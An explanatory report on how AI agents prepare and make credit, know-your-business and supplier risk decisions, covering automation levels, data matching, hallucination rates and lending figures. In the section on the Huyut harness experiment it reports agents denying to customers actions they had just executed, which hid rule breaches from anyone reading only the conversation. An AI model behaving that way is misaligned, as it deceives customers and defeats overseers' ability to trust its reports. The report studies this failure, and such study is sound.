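# How far AI agents automate credit, compliance and supplier risk decisions, and what people still decide

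## The three kinds of decision and four levels of automation

Businesses constantly assess other businesses. A bank decides whether to accept a company as a customer, a seller decides whether to let it pay later, and a manufacturer decides whether to depend on it for parts. Traditionally, people made these decisions using registry records, accounts, payment history and press reports. Banks and large companies now give parts of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model (software that takes in and produces text) chooses and carries out a series of steps, using tools such as database queries, to reach a set goal. Two years ago, industry surveys recorded hardly any such systems. By mid-2026, more than half of responding firms were piloting or using them, mostly in a limited way and under human oversight, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for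 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

An agent can automate the work of assembling a file without automating the decision based on it, but claims about AI in finance often conflate the two.

### One company, three applications

In one week, a small company that makes steel brackets might ask a steel merchant for £10,000 of steel with 60 days to pay, ask a bank for a business account, and bid for a contract to supply a carmaker. All three organisations would open a file on the company. The files would share much of the same information, such as its registry entry, owners and accounts, but a mistake would harm each organisation in a different way.

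The merchant wants to know whether the company will pay. Trade credit normally carries no interest and no security, as Open Education Alberta's *Trade Credit* explains, so the merchant has little to fall back on if the company fails. A credit manager usually decides whether to give credit, and often sets a limit on the amount. Bullivant calculates in *The financial effects of credit management* that a seller with a 5% profit margin who loses £10,000 to a bad debt needs £200,000 of further sales to earn it back, which is twenty more paid orders of the same size. Refusing a company that would have paid costs the merchant the £500 profit on a £10,000 order, plus whatever the company would have bought later.

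If the other £9,500 of the price is cost, the merchant breaks even when five in a hundred such orders go unpaid, because the 95 paid orders earn £47,500 and the five unpaid ones lose £47,500. So it should say yes only if it puts the chance of non-payment below 5%. This leaves out repeat business, which is a reason to be more generous, and late payment, which is a reason to be less generous. Bullivant reckons that waiting for overdue money usually costs sellers ten times as much as bad debts do.

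The bank has to carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which regulated firms use to establish who a customer is and what risk of financial crime the customer poses. When the customer is a company, banks often call this know-your-business (KYB), and the work includes finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, possibly through other companies. Typically an analyst builds the file and a compliance officer decides the doubtful cases. Approving the wrong customer may give a money launderer an account and expose the bank to penalties, while rejecting an honest bracket-maker leaves it with no way to pay wages but has almost no visible effect on the bank.

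The carmaker makes a supplier risk assessment, a judgment of how likely a supplier is to fail, break the law or interrupt deliveries. A purchasing manager usually decides whether to use the supplier, with help from legal or risk staff. Wrongly approving a supplier may stop an assembly line for lack of a small part, while wrongly rejecting one makes the carmaker pay more elsewhere and depend on fewer suppliers. The carmaker also has to repeat the assessment, because a sound supplier can become insolvent within months.

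The three kinds of decision also differ in how soon mistakes are discovered. The merchant discovers a wrong approval within a few months, but the bank may never discover one. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects only about 2% of criminal money flows. In all three, a wrong rejection is rarely discovered, because the company goes elsewhere and nobody sees how it would have turned out. This makes it hard to show that an automated system, or the people who decided before it, made good decisions.

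### Rules, scores and agents

Firms describe at least three quite different technologies as AI, and all three may handle the bracket-maker's file.

A fixed rule is a condition set in advance, such as "refuse any company less than a year old" or "send any company with a foreign owner to a specialist." It gives the same answer every time, and one failed condition can decide the case even if the rest of the file looks good.

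A statistical scoring model weighs factors against each other, so a strong payment record can make up for thin profits. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) defines credit scoring as any automated, statistical system that expresses a borrower's credit risk, relative to other borrowers, as a number. To build a model, a lender collects past accounts with known outcomes, some repaid and some in default. By a traditional rule of thumb, the lender needs at least 1,500 defaults. Statistical procedures then select the characteristics that best predicted default and weight each one. Development is expensive, but the Federal Reserve Board points out that scoring a few million cases costs little more than scoring a few hundred.

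An agent, by contrast, uses a language model to choose each step in light of the one before, instead of following a programmed sequence. Suppose the merchant asks one to prepare a credit file on the bracket-maker. It queries the company register, finds that the company changed its name last year, searches for court judgments under the old name as well, retrieves the accounts, notices that a page is missing and requests it. An agent can also use material that a scoring model cannot take in directly. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025), a review of 60 papers, contrasts the structured data behind traditional methods, such as financial ratios, with the free text that language models can process, such as analyst reports and executives' comments. However, Mills warns that these models may give different answers to similar questions, which is a problem for a firm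 that must show why it treated one customer differently from another.

US bank regulators draw nearly the same boundaries. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance that three federal agencies issued together in April, uses the term "model" for complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The term excludes deterministic rule-based processes. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI at all, because the agencies consider it new and fast-changing.

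In practice, firms combine the three. An agent can call a scoring model as one of its tools, and a fixed rule can then turn the score into an approval. A reader told that "AI approved the application" therefore learns little without knowing which component did what. The label "agentic" doesn't clarify this either. Mills complains that firms now attach it to old rules-based workflows with little real autonomy.

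A high rate of automatic approval at a lender is not in itself evidence about agents, because rules and scores automated much of consumer lending decades before anyone built a language-model agent. Department stores and finance companies began to use credit scoring in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used it. Some lenders used the score to support an underwriter's judgment, and others based the decision on the score alone. Scoring later spread to small-business loans, but people still decided multimillion-dollar loans to larger companies, because each loan was too unusual for a standard system.

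The same caution applies to trade credit. Atradius, which insures sellers against customers who don't pay, reports in *AI, automation and the next era of trade credit underwriting* (2026) that it automatically processes more than 70% of the 3.4 million credit limit applications it receives each year. That share is impressive, even though the figure is the company's own, but Atradius attributes it to machine-learning models and doesn't mention agents.

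### Four levels, from preparation to review after the fact

Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels, each named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Mills adopted these five levels for retail finance.

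These roles suit open-ended work, such as a research report that a user and an agent draft together. They fit less well when a file ends in a decision that either takes effect or doesn't. One of Mills's examples of the consultant role is an AI system that recommends small-business lending decisions while underwriters "guide edge cases". It is unclear from the example whether an underwriter also approves the ordinary cases, which is the main thing to know for the bracket-maker. A simpler scale has four levels, based on when, if ever, a person judges the case.

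The lowest level is preparation. The agent gathers and summarises the bracket-maker's accounts, payment record and press coverage. The credit manager reads the summary and decides the credit limit. A bank analyst who asks for a summary of a KYC file is also working at this level.

At the recommendation level, the agent also proposes an outcome, such as approving £10,000 at 60 days, and no steel leaves the yard until the manager agrees. Mills gives a compliance example in which an AI system investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report to the authorities, and an analyst approves the filing. The person still formally makes the decision, but may exercise little judgement when two hundred proposals arrive in a day.

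Under review by exception, the system decides routine cases and sends only unclear or high-stakes ones to a person. The merchant might let it grant any limit up to £15,000 if the score is high enough, the accounts are recent and the ownership hasn't changed. The bracket-maker meets all three conditions, so the steel ships without anyone at the merchant looking at the file. McKinsey recommends roughly this arrangement for KYC, with people handling only the most complex exceptions, typically less than 15 to 20% of the total. McKinsey bases that figure on its own experience with clients, and it sells help with such projects. The arrangement's weakness is that the system also sorts the cases, so a bad case it mistakes for a routine one never reaches the person who might have caught it.

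With review after the fact, the system decides every application, including the odd ones, and people later check a sample or watch overall figures such as the share of customers who default. If the system wrongly refuses the bracket-maker, the merchant finds out only if that application is in the sample or the company complains.

The same agent could work at any of the four levels. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple task. A merchant may want to move up a level when it gets a better model, but someone there still has to change the permissions. The merchant can also set different levels for different outcomes, such as letting the system approve small limits alone but having a person confirm every refusal.

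### Automating tasks and automating decisions

Suppose the merchant's credit file takes ten steps: identify the right company, pull its register entry, trace its owners, get the accounts, calculate the ratios, get the payment record, search the news, check the sanctions lists, write a summary, and set the limit. An agent does the first nine. The merchant may save most of its staff time and can fairly say that it has automated 90% of the process, but a person still decides every application.

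Conversely, a lender automates all of its decisions but very few of its tasks when clerks type in paper forms and a scoring model then accepts or refuses applications with no further check.

The preparatory steps can still cause harm. A credit manager who sees only the agent's summary cannot weigh a court judgment that the agent missed. But the manager has a chance to question the summary before the error affects the applicant, whereas an automatic refusal reaches the applicant without that check.

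The automation share measures decisions separately from tasks. It is the fraction of final decisions that take effect without a person judging the case.

*automation share = final decisions that take effect with no person judging the case ÷ all final decisions*

The share of decisions automated is zero by definition at the levels of preparation and recommendation, however much work the agent does. It is 100% under review after the fact. Only review by exception gives a share in between, and that share depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. For example, the merchant might receive 1,000 applications in a month, 800 for limits of £5,000 and 200 for limits of £100,000. The agent does the first nine steps on every file. The system also decides the small applications, and the credit manager decides the large ones. The merchant runs five AI systems, and only this one makes decisions.

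| Unit | Calculation | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 9,800 of 10,000 | 98% |
| Cases | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Use cases | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Money | £4 million of £24 million | 17% |

All four percentages are true of the same office in the same month, but only the percentage of cases is the automation share as defined above. The money figure is also useful because it shows that people still judge most of what the merchant stands to lose. The step figure measures tasks rather than cases, and the use-case figure gives equal weight to a system that makes one decision a year and one that makes a million.

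Published surveys measure autonomy in different units. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 2% of AI use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 edition of the Bank's survey, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. The first figure is a share of use cases and the second a share of firms, so together they don't show whether autonomy changed in those two years. Neither figure measures the share of decisions that are automated.

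Customer checks add a complication because one customer can set off many screening alerts, which are possible matches with a sanctions list, a list of political office-holders or bad press. If a hundred new customers raise ten alerts each and the system clears nine of the ten for every customer, it has handled 90% of the alerts, but a person still has to review one alert for each of the hundred customers.

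## How an agent gets from business records to a recommendation

An agent did nine of the ten steps in the merchant's credit file, and an error in an early step carries through to the later ones.

Suppose the bracket-maker trades as Northgate Brackets. Its application gives a name, an address and a request for £10,000 of steel on 60 days' credit. The merchant's software passes these details to a language model, along with the merchant's credit policy, a list of tools the model may use and an instruction to prepare a credit recommendation. This software, which engineers call the harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can call, how many steps it can take and whether anything checks its actions before they take effect.

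Much of the information the agent needs is in commercial databases. Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), an American company, has sold business information since 1841. Its database covers 642 million businesses, up from just over 300 million five years earlier, with 11,000 fields per record, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The data used to be spread across separate systems. Human analysts could work with these because they could wait for results and puzzle over ambiguous names, but agents couldn't. So D&B merged the systems into one graph, a database that stores companies, owners and executives and the links between them. This account comes from D&B's chief data and analytics officer, Gary Kotovets, so it is a description of how the system should work rather than independent evidence of how well it does.

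### Matching the name to a company

Before the agent can look anything up, it has to identify the company the application refers to. Matching a name or record to the real company or person is called entity resolution. For example, there might be a Northgate Brackets Ltd, a Northgate Brackets (Holdings) Ltd at the same address, and a dissolved company that once used the same name. D&B gives each business a nine-digit identifier, the D-U-N-S Number. Once the agent has the right number, it can use it instead of the name in every later query.

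Older tools for matching against D&B's records show how matching works. Alteryx's *Business Match Tool*, which works on US addresses, first standardizes the address. It also requires a company name, because many businesses can share one address, and converts the name into a code for how it sounds, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" match. The service that Salesforce documents for its developers returns up to ten candidate matches. The user sets the minimum confidence between 5 and 10, with a default of 8.

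Raising the minimum confidence lets fewer wrong matches through but leaves more applications with no match, and a person has to look those up. The merchant would have to check a sample of matches by hand to find out how often they are wrong, because a confidence of 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

D&B now runs a matching engine behind every agent query, so that the answer is about one verified company rather than any company with a similar name. The match still depends on the details in the application. If Northgate gives only its trading name and a mobile number, the engine may not be able to tell the operating company from its parent.

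### Calling the tools and reading the records

The agent reaches D&B through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI systems to outside data sources and tools. D&B runs a server that publishes a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. The harness gives this list to the model. To look up Northgate's ownership, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the D-U-N-S Number. The harness sends the request to the server and adds the answer to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. With MCP, the merchant doesn't have to build a separate connection to every database, but the standard doesn't affect whether the answers are correct.

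Anthropic's *D&B Risk Analytics*, a directory page for users of its Claude models, lists 24 such tools, including company search, scores and ratings, financial data, public filings, corporate links, ultimate beneficial owners and screening alerts. The merchant's agent might call half a dozen of them. Anthropic warns on the same page that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that the tools will work as intended or stay the same. The merchant's system could therefore change after testing even if the merchant altered nothing.

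D&B also requires each agent to map to a verified network address and register its own access key, a procedure that Kotovets calls "Know Your Agent". D&B can then identify which customer an agent belongs to and what data that customer has paid to see. A badly designed agent with a valid key still gets access.

The agent receives several kinds of information. Northgate's accounts are self-reported. Its credit score is a statistical prediction that the agent receives ready-made. Ownership links change over time, but D&B's older systems recorded them as fixed, with a chief executive attached to a company. According to VentureBeat, the new graph can follow such changes. That matters to the merchant if Northgate's director previously ran two steel fabricators that failed, because neither failure would appear in Northgate's own filings.

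Companies House, the official register of UK companies, is an alternative source for some of this. It provides filings, directors and declared owners for free, including through a data service that software can query, and identifies each company by an eight-character number. For a small British company such as Northgate, the agent could get the legal part of the file directly from the register. It would not get a credit score or a record of how promptly Northgate pays its suppliers, and a foreign parent's own filings would be in another country's register. D&B brings these records together, and Dun & Bradstreet (2025) reports coverage of more than 200 countries. The merchant could sensibly use both, checking D&B's copy against the register.

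Neither source contains Northgate's current order book or bank balance. The agent would have to get those from the company's own accounting software. Anthropic's directory also lists a connector for one such program, Zoho Books, but Northgate would have to give the merchant access.

### From the records to a draft

The model now compares its findings with the merchant's policy. Suppose the accounts show a small profit, the filings include one settled court judgment for £2,000, and the credit score is about average. The policy allows limits up to £15,000 for companies with recent accounts and no unpaid judgments. The agent drafts a recommendation to approve a £10,000 limit with 60 days to pay, and includes a paragraph of reasons.

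D&B attaches a link to each answer so that a user can, in Kotovets's words, "validate it all the way back to the original source". The credit manager can use the link to check the £2,000 judgment in seconds. But the links only support what is in the draft. If the agent never searched for judgments under Northgate's former name, the manager will have no link to any that exist. And if the agent matched the wrong Northgate, the links will lead to genuine documents about another company.

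The draft then goes either to a person or to another system. Dun & Bradstreet advertises its connectors as a way for AI systems to consult its data before actions such as approving a supplier. The company says its link with Claude lets customers automate the writing of risk decision documents. Firms can use the same tools at any of the four levels of automation, so buying them doesn't show what share of decisions a firm has automated.

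### Three agents and one company

Larger firms may divide the work between several agents. VentureBeat describes a workflow in which one agent checks credit, a second runs the KYC check and a third assesses supplier risk, each querying D&B at a different step. If each agent matches the company's name to a D&B record separately, the finished file could combine the operating company's credit score with the holding company's owners, and each part would look reasonable on its own.

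Suppose each agent finds the right company 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely, then:

*chance that all three are right = 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94*

Out of 1,000 files, about 59 would contain at least one match to the wrong company. Similarly, if each of the agent's nine steps on the credit file were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 83% of files would be free of error. Many of the errors in the rest would be too small to change the recommendation.

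In practice the matching errors probably aren't independent, because a name that confuses one agent is likely to confuse the others. In the extreme case, if all three always failed on the same files, 980 of the 1,000 files would be right and the other 20 would be entirely about the wrong company. That makes 94% close to the worst possible result at this level of accuracy. But those 20 files would be harder to spot, because nothing in them conflicts.

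D&B uses a verification agent that the other agents consult to confirm that they are still working on the same company, a check Kotovets describes as "almost like a digital handshake". The verification agent uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol for exchanging messages between agents. D&B's 2025 launch announcement describes a similar Match Agent, which supplies the D-U-N-S Number throughout a workflow.

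Passing one number along prevents mixed files but doesn't correct a wrong first match. In the example, 20 files in 1,000 would still be about the wrong company, with all three agents in agreement. The merchant could instead have each agent match the name separately and stop whenever the results differ. If the agents' errors were independent, a person would have to review about 59 files in 1,000, and almost no wrong match would get through. But three agents that send the same name to the same matching engine will mostly repeat the same mistake. A better check uses different evidence, such as the Companies House number, which British companies must print on their order forms.

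### Old records and missing figures

Even when an agent matches the right company, the record may be out of date. A private company in Britain normally has nine months after its financial year ends to file accounts, so just before the next set is due, the latest accounts on the register can describe its position 21 months ago. Northgate might have lost its largest customer since then.

D&B runs about 100 billion data quality checks a month, according to VentureBeat. That is about 156 for each of its 642 million records, and each record has 11,000 fields. These checks can find an impossible date or two records that contradict each other, but not an event that nobody has reported yet. The agent should at least date every figure so that the credit manager doesn't mistake an old balance sheet for a current one.

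The merchant's own records may be no better. Its sales ledger could list Northgate under three spellings and record the late payments under only one. In a July survey of 10,000 businesses, Dun & Bradstreet (2026) found that only 6% had data ready for expanding their use of AI. The company sells products to fix this problem, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

Many small British companies publish a balance sheet but no profit and loss account, so an agent told to calculate Northgate's profit margin may not have the figures it needs. It should report that the margin is unavailable, but a language model may instead produce a plausible number. Dun & Bradstreet promotes its data as protection against such inventions, known as hallucinations. Having the right figure on record does remove the need to guess, but the data is less help when that figure is missing.

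How readily do current models guess? Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a benchmarking firm, measures this with factual questions in fields such as business, law and health. The firm calls the result the hallucination rate:

*guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)*

The guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 59%, it gets about 15 wrong and gives partial answers or none to the other 10. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis.

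Leading models guess at widely different rates. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, a setting that lets a model reason for longer. The rates for Google's models are much lower. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an October article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports Artificial Analysis's figures as 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis also lists Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so a merchant may change the rate by changing the effort setting.

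A more accurate model isn't necessarily more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly.

These figures measure recall, but a credit agent looks things up, so they don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would invent a profit margin after a database returned a blank. Looking things up doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked about MCP and searches for "Multi Client Persistence". A low guessing rate is a reason for the merchant to prefer one model over another, but a simple program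 that rejects any draft containing a figure without a source link would probably protect the merchant better.

### Skipped rules

An agent can identify the right company, have complete and current records, and still break the firm's rules. A bank or merchant usually gives the model its policy as text, and the model may misread it, misapply it or never retrieve the relevant page. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested how much these failures depend on the harness when the model stays the same.

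The experiment used a simulated retail bank with a 40-section operations manual. The manual's rules paraphrased European law on matters such as withdrawing from a loan, refunding unauthorised payments and screening transfers. Huyut wrote 156 customer cases, many in contrasting sets, such as loans signed 13, 14 and 15 days earlier with a 14-day limit for withdrawing. In every case the customer sent a second message, and when the right answer was no, the customer used it to press for an exception.

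Four mid-sized models that a bank could run on its own computers each handled every case in five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. In the pipeline, the bank's software ran all the lookups beforehand and the model returned one decision. In the tool loop, the model had the whole manual and called tools one at a time. The other three harnesses were variations on that loop. One made the model search the manual for the relevant section, one added a long, harmless customer history, and one had a second copy of the same model review each action and message before it took effect.

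Huyut scored the actions the agent carried out as well as its messages, and counted a case as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. The table gives the percentage of correct cases.

| Harness | DeepSeek v4 Flash | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 90.5 |
| Tool loop | 84.6 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 88.8 |
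| Manual by search | 89.7 | 87.8 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 87.3 |
| Long history | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| Reviewer | 92.9 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 92.1 |

The harness made only a modest difference on average, but it changed Qwen's result by 11.5 percentage points. Qwen ranked first in the harness with the reviewer and last in the one where it had to search the manual. A bank that tested Qwen in one harness and deployed it in another could badly misjudge how often it would break the rules. For the newer DeepSeek model, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is only suggestive, because the statistical test fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

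The reviewer was the most effective addition. Compared with the plain tool loop, it reduced the share of cases with a forbidden action or message from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests, but the models had to process about 1.8 times as much input text. Violations were more common when the model searched the manual and retrieved no relevant section (17.1% of cases) than when it retrieved one (10.3%).

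The models almost never broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking identity before disclosing a balance. Most of their failures came from rules that required counting days. They applied the 14-day withdrawal rule correctly in only 67% to 71% of cases, whatever the harness. The reviewer didn't help, presumably because it made the same mistake as the agent. Huyut recommends ordinary program code for such rules. The merchant's requirement for recent accounts also involves counting days, so code would suit it better than a language model.

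The failure rates may not apply to other systems. The bank and its customers were artificial, and some of the manual's rules were stricter than the law. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Huyut notes that stronger or reasoning models might close the gap on dates. The tasks also involved customer service rather than credit or KYC decisions.

In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent denied to the customer that it had taken an action it had just taken. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal from a loan, and when the customer then asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and it couldn't process the withdrawal. A supervisor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, even though the log of executed actions showed the withdrawal. Two language models identified these denials, and Huyut checked a sample of 100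 conversations by hand without seeing the models' labels. The exact percentage is uncertain because the scripted second message may have encouraged the denials.

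## Credit: what is scored, drafted and decided automatically

The most automated part of lending relies little on agents, which do most of their work where people still make the decision. Someone who applies online for a $10,000 loan may get an answer in seconds from a scoring model and a few fixed rules, without anyone at the lender opening the file. If Northgate asks a bank for £400,000, people still decide, though some banks now use agents to write part of what they read. Northgate's request for trade credit also ended in a draft that a credit manager could read and change.

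### A score and two cut-offs

A consumer lender's scoring model estimates each applicant's chance of default, or failing to repay. The lender approves applicants below one cut-off, declines those above a second, higher cut-off, and refers the rest to an underwriter, an employee who judges the application.

Suppose the lender earns $900 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,100 on one that defaults. The merchant's arithmetic for bad debts applies here too:

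*break-even chance of default = 900 ÷ (900 + 5,100) = 15%*

Lending to an applicant with a 5% chance of default brings an expected profit of $600, while lending to one with a 30% chance brings an expected loss of $900. Spending $60 of an underwriter's time on either application will seldom change the decision. At 14%, the expected profit is only $60, and a payslip could change the decision. The lender might therefore set cut-offs at 10% and 20% and have underwriters review only the applicants in between. It will usually add fixed rules, such as referring anyone whose identity it can't confirm, however good their score.

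The lender can change its automation share without changing the model. If it moves both cut-offs to 15%, it refers nobody and automates every decision. A rising share may therefore mean that the model has improved, or only that the lender has narrowed the middle band.

The cut-offs also depend on the estimates being about right. For *CredWise*, a research prototype for credit decisions, Tiwari (2026) trained a scoring model on loans from the American online lender Lending Club and tested it on loans from 2018. The model's raw estimates differed from the actual default rates by 29 percentage points on average, probably because Tiwari gave defaults extra weight in training. Calibration, a standard correction, reduced the gap to 6 points. For one applicant, it lowered the estimated chance of default from 90% to 61%. Calibration doesn't change the order of the applicants, so a lender that checked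 only the ranking would miss the problem. If it then applied its cut-offs to the raw estimates, it would decline many people it meant to approve.

CredWise sorts applicants into low risk (below 15%), medium risk (15% to 30%) and high risk (30% or more). Tiwari leaves the decision to a person in all three bands, although a lender could turn them directly into approve, refer and decline.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. Its system decides 8,000 of them, averaging $10,000 each, and refers the other 2,000, averaging $60,000, to underwriters. The automation share is 80% by count but 40% by value requested ($80 million of $200 million).

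The lender could also count only the loans it makes. If the system approves 5,600 of its 8,000 applications and the underwriters approve 400 of their 2,000, then 93% of the 6,000 loans were approved without a person's review. If the system approves only 1,600 and the underwriters approve 1,400, that share is 53%. The system decided 80% of the applications in both cases.

### What Upstart counts as fully automated

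Upstart, an American company, runs an online marketplace through which more than 100 banks and credit unions lend to consumers. In its annual results, Upstart (2026) reported that 91% of the 1,497,149 loans made in 2025 were fully automated, the same share as in 2024, when there were 697,092 loans. The number of loans that needed a person therefore roughly doubled, from about 63,000 to about 135,000.

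Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), for the second quarter of 2026, again reports 91%, down from 92% a year earlier. To count, a loan must be "originated end-to-end with no human involvement required by the Company". For personal loans, this covers every step from the first interest rate request to funding. For car loans and home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their houses, it covers only the steps up to approval, because local rules and outside parties require people to act before funding. The figure excludes Cash Line, a new product that lets customers draw money repeatedly.

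Upstart's 91% is a share of loans made, as are the 93% and 53% above. In the second quarter, 19.7% of rate requests led to a loan, which implies roughly 2.8 million requests for 558,000 loans. The 91% excludes the other 2.3 million or so requests, which ended with a refusal or with the borrower dropping out. Upstart's systems presumably handled nearly all of these too, since few companies could pay people to read millions of requests a quarter, but the figure doesn't show how many refusals a person looked at.

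The definition counts human involvement only if it is "by the Company", so work by a partner bank's employee or a car dealer doesn't count. Upstart's partner banks have been the lenders of record, but Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reports that Upstart intends its own national bank to replace them as the "primary originator". If that happens, more of the people in the process will work for Upstart, and the 91% figure will be harder to reach.

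Among the loans Upstart makes, the share that no employee judged for credit risk is probably higher than 91%. Upstart also uses AI to verify income and identity and to detect fraud, and a loan isn't counted in the 91% if an employee has to check a payslip, even if the model alone determined whether to lend and at what rate.

None of this requires an agent. Upstart says it underwrites loans with its own risk models, and language models have a supporting role. MarketBeat, an investor news service, reports that Upstart uses language models to check car-loan documents automatically, which has reduced funding times by 12%.

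Upstart judges its models partly by whether loans earn the return it predicted when they were made. It expects five of the twelve quarterly batches of personal loans from April 2023 to March 2026 to fall short, but an equal investment in all twelve should still earn about 10.8% a year, in line with the overall target. This is useful evidence that the automated system isn't approving loans recklessly, although returns also depend on the economy and don't show whether underwriters would have chosen better. Most of the risk falls on others. In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61% of the loans by value, partner lenders kept or bought 31%, and Upstart held 8%.

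### Drafting the case for a business loan

Suppose Northgate asks its bank for £400,000 to buy a laser cutter. The bank can't decide this by score as easily as it could a personal loan, because it has made few similar loans and seen even fewer default. Traditionally, an analyst studies the company and writes a credit memo setting out its finances, the risks and the case for lending. A credit officer then decides, or a committee if the loan is large.

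An agent starts by extracting figures from Northgate's accounts, which may arrive as a scanned document, and entering them in the bank's standard layout. It finds £150,000 of annual cash profit to cover £96,000 of annual repayments:

*debt service cover = 150,000 ÷ 96,000 = 1.56*

The bank's policy requires at least 1.25, so Northgate passes. A second agent checks that the totals add up, that no year is missing and that the draft follows the policy. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* recommends this division of labour, in which one layer of agents calculates and drafts, another monitors each step, and a third combines the findings into a memo.

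However, a note in the accounts shows that £40,000 of the profit was an insurance payout after a flood. Without it, debt service cover is 1.15 and Northgate fails the test. An agent that checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with 1.56. A better one will read the note, give both ratios and suggest a question for the company, such as whether the flood also reduced its sales. The credit officer still has to judge whether the lower ratio is the right one, because a flood that closed the workshop for two months may have lowered the profit of a healthy business.

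After the bank lends, an agent can recalculate the ratio whenever Northgate files accounts, compare the result with the conditions in the loan agreement and alert the officer if the company is close to breaching one. It can also answer questions about the whole portfolio, such as how many borrowers have cover below 1.25. Tiwari built a component of this kind into CredWise and sensibly let it read approved database tables but not change them, since its purpose is to warn people.

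Deutsche Bank uses agents to help draft credit analyses, while credit officers spend their time where their judgment matters. The bank's chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, told McKinsey that financial analysis and assessing a borrower's business model were among the first uses it considered. He says that clients no longer wait weeks for a decision, but also that "it's early days", and he gives no figures for the number of loans or the quality of the drafts.

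McKinsey describes a similar system at an unnamed institution. The agents there draft assessments of corporate clients' financial risk and flag missing information and departures from policy. The credit officer must review the draft, and edit it where needed, before anyone can approve it as final, so the system works at the level of preparation and a person signs off. The institution halved the time it spends on these assessments. If they take up 40% of the work on a loan, this cuts the total work by 20%, but the automation share remains zero.

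McKinsey suggests going further, with agents making instant decisions in simple, low-risk cases and people reviewing only the exceptions, as in consumer lending. In moderately complicated cases, agents could prepare the analysis and credit officers would step in selectively. The most complex cases would stay mostly manual. McKinsey presents this as a design for banks to adopt, and neither of its two examples works this way.

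PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), an October article on a payments news site, reports that lenders now use AI to rate companies and write credit memos, and that many haven't revised their internal policies to match. Suppose a bank's policy requires an analyst to prepare each memo and an officer to review it, so that two people examine every borrower. If an agent takes over the analyst's part, the officer becomes the first person to look at the accounts, yet the policy still appears to be satisfied. The bank would have to decide who now checks the extracted figures against the originals. The April guidance from US regulators doesn't cover agents, so it won't settle that question.

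### Do language models choose better borrowers?

A bank that lets an agent recommend loans, as well as draft memos, needs to know whether the agent can tell good borrowers from bad ones. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tests a team of language-model agents modelled on a bank's credit department. The first group of agents organises the applicant's data and calculates measures such as debt relative to income. A second group assesses the risks and rewards of lending, another agent weighs them against each other, and a final one approves or rejects the application.

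The main test used 200 cases from a German credit dataset, each with 20 facts about the applicant and a label of good or bad credit risk. The best version of MASCA, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, classified 60% of them correctly. GPT-4o alone got 45.5% right, and 36% when the researchers told it to think step by step. On a second dataset of 2,690 loans, MASCA scored 66.7%, against 60.5% for GPT-4o alone.

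Despite these gains, MASCA was less accurate on both datasets than a lender that approved every applicant would have been. The published results imply that 132 of the 200 applicants in the German test were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time. On the second dataset, it would have been right about 81% of the time.

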